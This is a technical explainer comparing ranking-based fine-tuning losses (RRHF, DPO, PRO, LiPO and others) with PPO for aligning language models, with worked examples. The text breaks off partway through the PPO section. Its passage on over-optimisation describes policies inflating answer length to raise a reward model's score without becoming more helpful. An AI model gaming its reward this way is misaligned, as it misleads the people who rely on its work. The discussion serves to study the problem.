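# Ranking-based fine-tuning versus PPO for aligning language models with a reward signal

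## The reward signal and the training problem both methods address

Ranking-based fine-tuning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) both train a language model to produce responses that earn a higher reward, a number representing how good a response is. Developers apply them after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the internet. A pretrained model writes fluently but often makes a poor assistant, because continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. A ranking method scores several responses to the same prompt and trains the model to give the better-scored ones higher probability. In PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes a response and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded responses more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model.

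### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learn" and "-ing", for instance). Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

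π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and m is the response's length in tokens. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The product shrinks quickly with length (for 200 tokens at 0.9 each, it is less than one in a billion), so in practice researchers usually use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They call both the distribution π and the model being trained a policy.

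Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these probabilities. Someone supplies a good response, and training raises the log-probability of each of its tokens. OpenAI used SFT for InstructGPT, its instruction-following models, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). SFT can learn only from responses worth imitating, not from bad ones. Demonstrations also cost more than judgements, because writing a good answer is usually harder than saying which of two is better.

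### Where the reward comes from

Those cheaper judgements are the raw material of a reward model. Labellers see two responses to one prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, typically a copy of the SFT model with a single number as its output, then learns to predict their choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

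Here w and l stand for the winning and losing response, and r is the reward model's score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) averaged over the pairs. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero. To get more comparisons from each labelling session, they asked labellers to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

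A reward model of this kind only roughly approximates human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy. A model that gives each answer a single score also cannot represent cyclic preferences, which can arise in a group even when each person is consistent. Zeng and colleagues construct such a case with three people, in which two thirds prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first.

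For some tasks, a program called a verifier can replace the reward model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer checkers and theorem provers among its examples. In mathematics, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns right or wrong. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a toolkit that accepts both 0.5 and 1/2 for 2/4, which an exact text match would not. They also discarded problems that asked for a proof, which answer matching cannot check, and multiple-choice questions, where a guess can earn the reward without useful reasoning.

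A verifier avoids the noise of human preference but checks only what its programmer specified. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained purely on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its writing. Zeng and colleagues describe how its developers added later training stages to fix this in DeepSeek-R1. Most of what people ask of an assistant, such as writing a letter of condolence, has no verifier.

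### The objective

Whichever source supplies the reward, the standard goal has the same form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

E denotes an average over prompts x from a training collection and responses y sampled from the policy π. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the SFT model, that the policy should stay close to. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It equals the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two models' distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

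Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that picks A 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the reference model. If β is 0.1, the penalty for this policy is under 0.04, and the policy that maximizes average reward minus the penalty picks A more than 99.99% of the time. If β is 1, the best policy picks A about 73% of the time.

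Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far from the reference model. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward could collapse onto one high-scoring answer per prompt.

The problem has an exact solution, a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. Rescaling is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible response. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different 100-token responses.

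Ordinary differentiation does not solve this problem. In SFT, the response is given and its probability is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) follows directly. Here, the policy samples the response through a series of random draws. A small change to a parameter shifts the probability of each token slightly, but the sampled text either stays the same or changes by a whole token, so its reward does not vary smoothly with the parameters. The average reward over all responses does vary smoothly, but computing it exactly requires the same impossible sum.

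Reinforcement learning gets past the obstacle with an identity from the early 1990s, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, take as the starting point for the whole family of algorithms. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the policy, so we can estimate it by sampling responses and averaging the gradients that SFT would use for them, weighting each by the reward. The reward needs no gradient, so a verifier can supply it. The estimate is noisy because every token in a response gets the same weight. A long derivation that is sound until a slip in its last line receives the same zero as nonsense. Much of PPO's machinery, including its value model (a second network that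 predicts the reward still to come), exists to reduce this noise.

Ranking losses avoid the sampling problem differently, by treating the sampled responses as fixed data. They use the model's own probabilities for these responses to define a loss that falls when the probabilities line up with the rewards, and differentiation then works exactly as it does in SFT. But this loss is not directly connected to the objective. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known ranking loss, does not guarantee how much the expected reward will rise when the loss falls. Much of the dispute between the two approaches is about whether this gap matters in practice.

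### Fresh samples, best-of-n and over-optimisation

Both approaches need sampled responses, and the results depend on which version of the model generated them. Lanchantin and colleagues classify training runs by the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model.

- Offline training never refreshes it: a team samples four responses to every prompt from the SFT model, scores them once, and trains on that fixed set to the end.
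- Semi-online training refreshes it periodically, for example by copying the current parameters to the sampling model after every ten updates.
- Online training refreshes it at every step, so that the 500th update uses responses from the model as it stood after the 499th.

This choice is separate from the choice of loss. DPO was designed for offline data but runs in all three regimes, whereas PPO can use samples only if they are at most slightly stale. An experiment that compares offline DPO with PPO therefore changes both the loss and the data, and a win for PPO may come more from the fresh responses than from the algorithm.

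Best-of-n sampling uses a reward without training the policy. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a user asks how to whiten a shirt and n is four, the model writes four answers and the user sees only the one the reward model scored highest. Each question therefore takes n times as much computation to answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for how far this selection moves the output from the original distribution. The result is about 0.64 for four samples and only 5.9 for a thousand. Best-of-n is a useful comparison for ranking methods in particular. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with their ranking loss earned rewards close to the best among the sampled training responses. They concluded that the method in effect learns best-of-n, with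 the extra samples drawn during training instead of at every use.

All of these methods can over-optimise the reward, meaning that the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. For example, if a reward model favours long answers, the policy's answers grow longer and score better without becoming more helpful. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses lengthen in this way when they trained on open-ended requests. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised against a small model, the gold score first rose and then declined, both with PPO and with best-of-n.

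The data behind the reward model limits how far training can safely move the policy from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the safe KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Under that rule, ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more units of divergence. They prove their bounds in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, but the law also closely fitted their experiments with real language models.

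A policy can still get worse overall when a verifier supplies the reward. In experiments for *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented set of post-training recipes, researchers rewarded correct answers to grade-school math problems. Lowering the KL penalty let the policy drift further from its starting point, and as it did, its average score across a wider set of tests usually dropped.

### From PPO to ranking losses and group-based methods

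Researchers were already training language models against learned rewards in 2019 and 2020, for text continuation and summarisation. InstructGPT turned this into a standard pipeline of SFT on demonstrations, fitting a reward model to rankings, and then PPO against that reward model with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But PPO in its usual form needs four models at once (the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model) and a lot of tuning. Two simpler substitutes appeared in 2023. Yuan and colleagues' RRHF adds a ranking loss to SFT on the best response and needs one or two models during training. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

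Reasoning models then made reinforcement learning central again. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a lighter variant of PPO that drops the value model and judges each response against others to the same prompt. Later that year, the Tulu 3 team still used PPO for training with verifiers. DeepSeek-R1 applied GRPO on a large scale in 2025, and in 2026 *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* called GRPO "a natural default" for training with verifiable rewards.

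Studies have compared ranking losses first with PPO itself and more recently with its group-based successors. The PPO comparisons mostly covered dialogue and summarisation, on models that were small by later standards. Yuan and colleagues worked mainly with 7 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues with at most 6 billion. The newer comparisons include Lanchantin and colleagues' tests of DPO against GRPO on mathematics and open-ended requests. Results from one set of comparisons can't be assumed to hold for the other. GRPO lacks the value model that gives PPO its token-by-token estimates, so a ranking loss that matches GRPO may still do worse than a well-tuned PPO, and one that beat a poorly tuned PPO in 2023 may do no better than GRPO.

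## How a ranking loss turns rewards into an update

A ranking loss compares the order of a set of responses by reward with their order by the model's own scores. Yuan and colleagues implemented one such method, RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), with only 30 more lines of code than ordinary SFT. Most other ranking losses differ from RRHF's in one or two terms.

### RRHF step by step

Training starts with k responses to each prompt, which can come from the model itself, from other language models or from people. In most of Yuan and colleagues' experiments k was six, with four responses sampled from the starting model and two taken from a dataset of human preferences. A reward model gives each response i a reward rᵢ. The model in training then gives the same response a score of its own, the average log-probability of its tokens:

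pᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ log π(yᵢ,ₜ | x, yᵢ,<ₜ)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the response, yᵢ,ₜ is its t-th token, and yᵢ,<ₜ denotes the tokens before it. A score of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. Dividing by |yᵢ|, known as length normalisation, keeps a long response from scoring lower just because it has more token probabilities to multiply.

The ranking loss adds up the disagreements between the two orderings:

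L_rank = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), over all pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ

A pair adds nothing to the ranking loss if response i, which has the lower reward, also has the lower score. Otherwise, it adds the difference between the two scores. RRHF's total loss is the unweighted sum of this ranking loss and the usual SFT loss (cross-entropy) on the response with the highest reward.

Suppose a prompt has four responses with these rewards and scores:

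| Response | Reward | Score p | Push from the ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.2 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.0 | −2 |

Three of the six pairs are in the wrong order. Response 2 outscores response 1 by 0.3, response 4 outscores response 1 by 0.2, and response 4 outscores response 3 by 0.5. The ranking loss is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0.

The last column shows how gradient descent changes each score. The function max(0, z) has slope 1 wherever z is positive, so every misordered pair raises the score of its better response by one unit and lowers the score of its worse response by one unit, however large or small the disagreement. Response 1 is the better response in two misordered pairs, so it gets +2, and response 4 is the worse response in two, so it gets −2. The SFT term raises response 1's score further.

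Response 2 loses probability even though it has the second-highest reward. The loss pushes its score down because it is higher than response 1's, and no pair pushes it up, because response 2 already outscores responses 3 and 4 and those pairs have no gradient. (Group-based reinforcement learning would push response 2 up, because it weights each response by how far its reward lies above the group's average.) The downward push ends once response 1's score equals response 2's. Because ties incur no loss, the ranking loss would be zero if all four scores were equal.

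### What the ranking term adds

Without its ranking term, RRHF is just SFT on the best of several responses, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether the term improves results. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, on dialogue data with and without the term. Alpaca started at an average reward of −1.18 and reached −1.03 with the full method, but only −1.14 without the ranking term, so removing the term eliminated most of the improvement. The difference of 0.11 is larger than the spread across three repeated runs of a similar configuration, which ranged from −1.05 to −1.01. However, the same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, and this was a single ablation on one model.

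A comparison on summarisation supports the same conclusion. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post and either continued SFT on the best one or trained with a ranking loss on pairs of them. Their automatic judge preferred the SFT model's summaries to human-written ones 65% of the time, and the ranking model's about 86%. The ranking model also wrote longer summaries (about 38 words against 28), but human raters still favoured it when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. The benefit doesn't extend to every task, and in mathematics, lowering the probability of the worse responses can do serious damage.

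The ranking term improves how well p orders responses, which average reward does not measure. Yuan and colleagues used p to predict which of two responses human labellers had preferred. Alpaca's scores picked the right one 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Accuracy was 62% after RRHF and 46% after PPO, although the two models had the same average reward of −1.03. PPO had improved the model's own responses without teaching it to rank responses it was given. Presumably a model can also learn to rank given responses better than it learns to write its own.

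### Adding a margin: BRIO and SLiC-HF

RRHF's loss is a simplified version of an earlier one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, trained summarisation models to order candidate summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. The standard model they began with, BART, gave the better of two candidates the higher probability only 55% of the time. After training the figure was 80%. With candidates numbered from best to worst, the BRIO loss is

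L = Σ max(0, f(yⱼ) − f(yᵢ) + (j − i)·λ), over all pairs with i < j

The score f is the total log-probability divided by |y|^α, where α controls the strength of the length correction. RRHF's p is the case α = 1. The margin (j − i)·λ is new. It requires the better response to lead by λ if the two are neighbours in the ranking, by 2λ if they are two places apart, and so on.

In the four-response example, a λ of 0.1 raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.6. The three misordered pairs each add more, and a fourth pair also adds to the loss because response 2 leads response 4 by only 0.1, while the margin for two ranks is 0.2. This fourth pair pushes response 2 up by one unit, which cancels the downward push from its pair with response 1. Yuan and colleagues left the margins out because they got good results without them and λ takes time to tune.

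BRIO also shows why these methods keep an SFT term. A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so if all four scores in the example fell by 5, the loss would still be 1.0. The model can therefore shift probability from the whole list to unscored text without increasing the loss. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the ranking loss alone lost the ability to write summaries, though it could still choose between them, so they added cross-entropy on the human-written summary.

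The best weighting of the two terms seems to depend on the task. BRIO did best with the ranking loss multiplied by 100, which raised its main ROUGE score from 44.3 to 47.8. When Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100 for RRHF, performance got worse.

Zhao and colleagues' SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) works on one pair at a time and uses a fixed margin δ:

L = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ · log π(y_ref | x)

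Here y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ is the worse one, and λ is now the weight of the SFT term. The target y_ref can be the original SFT response or the best of the sampled ones, and the choice made little difference to the results. This loss uses the total log-probability, not divided by length. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1.0, so the gradient stops once the better response is about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. Even a small margin on average log-probabilities requires a much larger difference in probability. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a lead of 0.1 per token makes one about 22,000 times as probable as the other.

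None of these three methods needs a reference model. SLiC-HF replaces the KL penalty with the SFT term, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model without a second copy of the weights. In earlier work, the same group tried an explicit KL term, which performed about as well. Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF can omit the penalty because it samples before training, whereas PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing. This argument is only partly convincing, since fixed training data doesn't stop the policy from drifting. When they sampled from the policy during training instead, they had to add a KL penalty to get sensible text.

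### DPO: a ranking loss with a reference model

DPO reaches a similar-looking loss from the opposite direction. Rafailov and colleagues began with the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) rescaled to sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor that nobody can compute. Z depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels when the right-hand side takes the place of the reward. The usual loss for training a reward model then becomes a loss for training the policy:

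L_DPO = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. Cancelling Z loses nothing in principle, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy.

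The gradient raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x), both with the weight β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training normally starts from the reference model, where both implicit rewards are zero and the σ factor is 0.5. The factor falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the other's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. It never reaches zero, so even a correctly ordered pair contributes a little to the update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

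Using a reference model changes what counts as the right order. Suppose responses 1 and 2 in the example have 100 tokens each, so their total log-probabilities start at −120 and −90. RRHF raises response 1's score relative to response 2's until it is at least as high. DPO's loss depends only on how much each log-probability has changed from its value under the reference model. If training moves response 1 to −110 and response 2 to −100, then with β at 0.1 the implicit rewards are +1 and −1, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. Response 2 is still more probable, so a DPO-trained model can reach a low loss and still be more likely to write the worse response. This is consistent with the original objective, because a policy that must stay near its reference model shouldn't reverse a large difference in probability for a small gain in reward.

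At the first step, DPO's update does not depend on the model's scores p. Applied to all six pairs in the example, it pushes responses 1 to 4 by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 (each times β), whereas RRHF pushes response 3 up.

### PRO and the likelihood of a whole ranking

All the losses so far break a list into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model, from the statistics of rankings, instead gives a probability to the list as a whole. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best response from the full list, then the best of those left, until one remains. In each round, a response's chance of being the choice is proportional to the exponential of its score s. For n responses in order from best to worst,

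P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₙ) = ∏ exp(sₖ) / ( exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(sₙ) ), for k = 1 to n − 1

With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry formula, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the negative logarithm of this probability as a training loss. Its method, PRO, scores responses as RRHF does, by average log-probability per token, and also adds SFT on the best response. The weight of the SFT term increases with the number of responses in the list, from 0.05 for two to 0.45 for four.

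In the running example, response 1 wins the first round with probability 0.23, response 2 wins the second with probability 0.41, and response 3 beats response 4 with probability 0.38. The product is 0.036 and the loss is about 3.33. If all four scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have probability 0.042 and the loss would be 3.18, slightly lower than with the model's current scores.

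The pushes on the four responses are +0.77, +0.28, +0.23 and −1.27. Response 2 goes up this time. The first round, where response 1 is the correct choice, pushes it down, but the second round pushes it up by more because the loss keeps widening its lead over responses 3 and 4. Like DPO's gradient, PRO's shrinks as the order improves but never reaches zero.

Song and colleagues also saw a problem with treating every lower-ranked response alike, since the runner-up may be nearly as good as the winner and the last response may be terrible. To penalize bad responses heavily and near-misses only lightly, they proposed an optional dynamic temperature. In each round, it multiplies each lower-ranked response's score by the gap between its reward and the winner's, and multiplies the winner's score by the largest of those gaps.

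This works only if the rewards are on a suitable scale. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by a larger gap makes its exponential smaller, and past a certain point the push weakens. In the first round of the example, responses 2, 3 and 4 have gaps of 1, 1.5 and 3 and get downward pushes of 0.69, 0.27 and 0.25, so response 2 gets the largest push despite having the smallest gap. Dividing all the rewards by ten restores the intended order, with pushes of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07.

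PRO's temperature can matter a great deal in practice. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ranked solutions to school maths problems, and removing the temperature cut its accuracy from 18.7% to 7.2%. When they stopped the loss from explicitly pushing worse solutions down, the model scored 25.8% with the temperature and 25.4% without it. In their experiment, the reward gaps therefore seem to have helped mainly by limiting the harm from pushing worse solutions down.

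The same likelihood works with DPO's scores. Rafailov and colleagues derived that version in an appendix, and new methods still build on it. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adds protection against errors in the ranking, and *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives a Plackett-Luce loss from reinforcement learning, with DPO as the two-response case.

### LiPO: weighting pairs by their place in the list

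Search engines faced the problem of ordering a list long before language models did, and a field called learning to rank grew up around it. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, showed that the alignment losses correspond to losses this field already had, with the prompt in the role of the search query and the responses in the role of the documents. They then borrowed one that nobody had tried for alignment. Their LiPO-λ uses DPO's implicit rewards as scores s and DPO's logistic loss on every pair, but gives each pair its own weight:

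L = Σ Δᵢⱼ · log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), over all pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/D(τᵢ) − 1/D(τⱼ)|

The label ψ is a quality rating between 0 and 1, which Liu and colleagues computed as a response's average probability of beating the others in the list. The gain G is 2^ψ − 1. The rank τ is the response's current place when the list is sorted by the model's scores, and the discount D is the logarithm of 1 + τ. The weight is how much discounted cumulative gain would change if the two responses swapped places. Discounted cumulative gain is a standard search metric that adds up the gains in the list, counting those near the top more heavily. With base-2 logarithms, the gains in the first four places are multiplied by 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43.

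If we use the scores in the example as s, the model ranks the responses 2, 4, 1, 3. Responses 1 and 2 are in third and first place, so the position part of their weight is 0.5. Responses 3 and 4 are in fourth and second place, so theirs is 0.2. RRHF weights these two mistakes equally, while LiPO-λ gives more weight to the one involving first place, which makes sense for a chatbot because a user normally sees only one answer. The weights change as the model's ordering changes during training.

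*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) goes one step further and trains directly on a smooth approximation of the metric. The metric itself jumps whenever two responses change places, so it has no useful gradient.

The losses differ in what they keep from the reward and in when they stop pushing:

| Loss | Score for a response | Kept from the reward | Reference model | When a pair's ranking gradient stops |
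|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-probability per token | Order | No | When the better response draws level |
| BRIO | Log-probability divided by length^α | Order and distance in rank | No | When the lead reaches λ times the distance in rank |
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probability | Order | No | When the lead reaches δ |
| DPO | β × change in total log-probability from the reference model | Order | Yes | Never, but it fades |
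| PRO | Average log-probability per token | Order, plus gaps with the optional temperature | No | Never, but it fades |
| LiPO-λ | Same as DPO | Size of the gap in quality labels | Yes | Never, but it fades |

### What length normalisation changes

Dividing by length can reverse the comparison between two responses. Suppose response 1 has the higher reward and 100 tokens, while response 2 has 150 tokens. If their average log-probabilities per token are −1.2 and −0.9, response 2 is ahead, so RRHF lowers its probability. Their total log-probabilities are −120 and −135, which puts response 1 ahead by 15. SLiC-HF compares totals, so the pair would already be in the right order by a wide margin and its ranking loss would produce no update.

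Total log-probabilities fall with every extra token, so a long response nearly always starts with a lower total than a short one. If the long response is the better of the two, training may have to raise its probability enormously before the gradient becomes zero. If it is the worse one, the pair may never produce a gradient. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but the chance of sampling a response depends on its total log-probability, so RRHF's loss can be zero for a pair in which the worse response is still far more likely to be sampled. Averaging also divides the gradient by the length, so each token in a 300-token response gets a third of the weight of each token in a 100-token response.

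DPO uses a response's total log-probability but subtracts the reference model's total for the same response, which cancels most of the effect of length at the start of training. The effect can return as training goes on. If the policy raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 500-token response gains 5 in total and a 100-token response gains 1, so the longer one gets five times the implicit reward.

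The experiments don't make clear how much this affects output length. Zhao and colleagues' summaries grew from 24 words to about 38 under SLiC-HF, which does not normalise. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the length never stopped growing. But they point out that an earlier PPO system for the same task also produced longer summaries, so at least part of the growth probably came from the preferences rather than the loss.

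### What the size of the reward is worth

A loss that uses only the order of the rewards does not depend on their scale. Doubling every reward does not change RRHF's gradient, and an outlier score of 50 has the same effect as a score of 3 if either would rank first. This is useful because a reward model's scores may be widely spread on one prompt and close together on another. A team can also use such a loss to train on human rankings without scores. Yuan and colleagues chose comparisons over reward values partly because they considered them easier to learn.

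Liu and colleagues use two lists of responses to show what order alone leaves out. A list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 contains an excellent answer and a terrible one, while a list with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 contains three answers of nearly the same quality. An order-only loss treats the lists identically. In LiPO-λ, the gain part of the weight for the top and bottom responses is about fifty times larger in the first list. This matters because rewards are noisy. When two rewards are almost equal, their order is nearly random, yet RRHF enforces it as strongly as the order of a good answer and a dangerous one.

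Exact ties cause a different problem. A Plackett-Luce loss needs a strict order, so tied answers have to be put in an arbitrary one. RRHF's ranking term skips tied pairs, which suits verifiers that return only right or wrong, because their scores often tie. With two correct and two incorrect answers, the term compares each correct answer with each incorrect one and skips the other two pairs.

DPO can recover the size of the reward gap between two responses, but only if repeated judgements of the pair disagree. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the average DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is about 1 higher than B's, which is the gap the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that percentage. If a reward model scores A higher and always labels the higher score as the winner, A wins every time, and the loss keeps falling as A's lead in implicit reward grows without limit. The target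 is then the same whether the reward model scored A higher by 0.01 or by 10, and only β and the end of training limit how far the policy moves.

A loss can also keep the reward values themselves. *LIRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns the model's log-probabilities for the listed responses into shares P that sum to one, using a temperature to smooth them, and trains the model to maximize the average reward weighted by those shares. This raises the shares of responses with above-average rewards and lowers the shares of those below average, in proportion to the difference. Using the values brings back the problem of scale, so *LIRE* passes each prompt's rewards through a softmax before training.

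On a standard dialogue dataset, LIRE had the highest average win rate of the methods tested, with DPO second. This is weak evidence that using reward size helps, because one of the two reward models used to evaluate the results also provided LIRE's training rewards. LiPO-λ's wins over DPO are similarly hard to interpret, because it adds both the quality labels and the position weights.

Keeping the reward values has a drawback that DPO avoids. For two responses, the size of LIRE's update is proportional to P₁ · P₂ · (r₁ − r₂). The product P₁ · P₂ is largest, at 0.25, when both probabilities are 0.5. If the worse response has a probability of 0.99, the product is only about 0.01, so the model learns very slowly from one of its worst mistakes. DPO's weight instead approaches its maximum as the implicit reward of the worse response rises further above that of the better one.

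## How PPO turns rewards into an update

PPO estimates how much each token improved or worsened the expected reward and changes that token's probability accordingly, whereas a ranking loss raises or lowers the score of a whole response. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025; a different team from RRHF's) describe PPO's setup as a series of decisions in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward normally arrives only with the last token.

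### One iteration and its four models

Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The training program stores the probability of every token, which serves as a record of the old policy, π_old.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The reference model computes its own probability for every token, and the program subtracts a KL penalty from the reward.
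4. The value model predicts the reward still to come at every token.
5. The program combines rewards and predictions into an advantage for every token, using generalised advantage estimation (GAE).
6. The policy takes several gradient steps on these responses, using a clipped objective that discourages large changes. The value model trains on the same responses to improve its predictions.

This cycle updates only the policy and the value model, though some teams also update the reference model slowly. Keeping all four models loaded takes a lot of memory, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the resources needed to train the value model as a drawback of PPO. A verifier can replace the reward model, and the reference model is unnecessary without a KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues dropped the penalty in their maths experiments because a policy can't exploit a rule-based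 reward the way it can a learned one.

The KL penalty can be split across tokens because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The penalty for token t is β · (log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)). If a token has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model, and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07. The penalty is negative, and so acts as a bonus, when a token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative.

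### From rewards to token advantages

Write sₜ for the state before token t and V(sₜ) for the value model's prediction there. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the change in the prediction, plus any reward the token receives:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is the KL penalty with a minus sign, plus the reward model's score if t is the last token. After the last token V is zero. GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, adds up the later changes too, with shrinking weights:

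Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. To see what λ does, suppose a policy answers a maths problem in four steps, each treated as one token, with γ = 1 and no KL penalty. The policy makes a mistake in the second step, so its final answer is wrong and receives a reward of 0.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
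|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.16 | −0.5 |
| 2 (slip) | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.53 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | reward of 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

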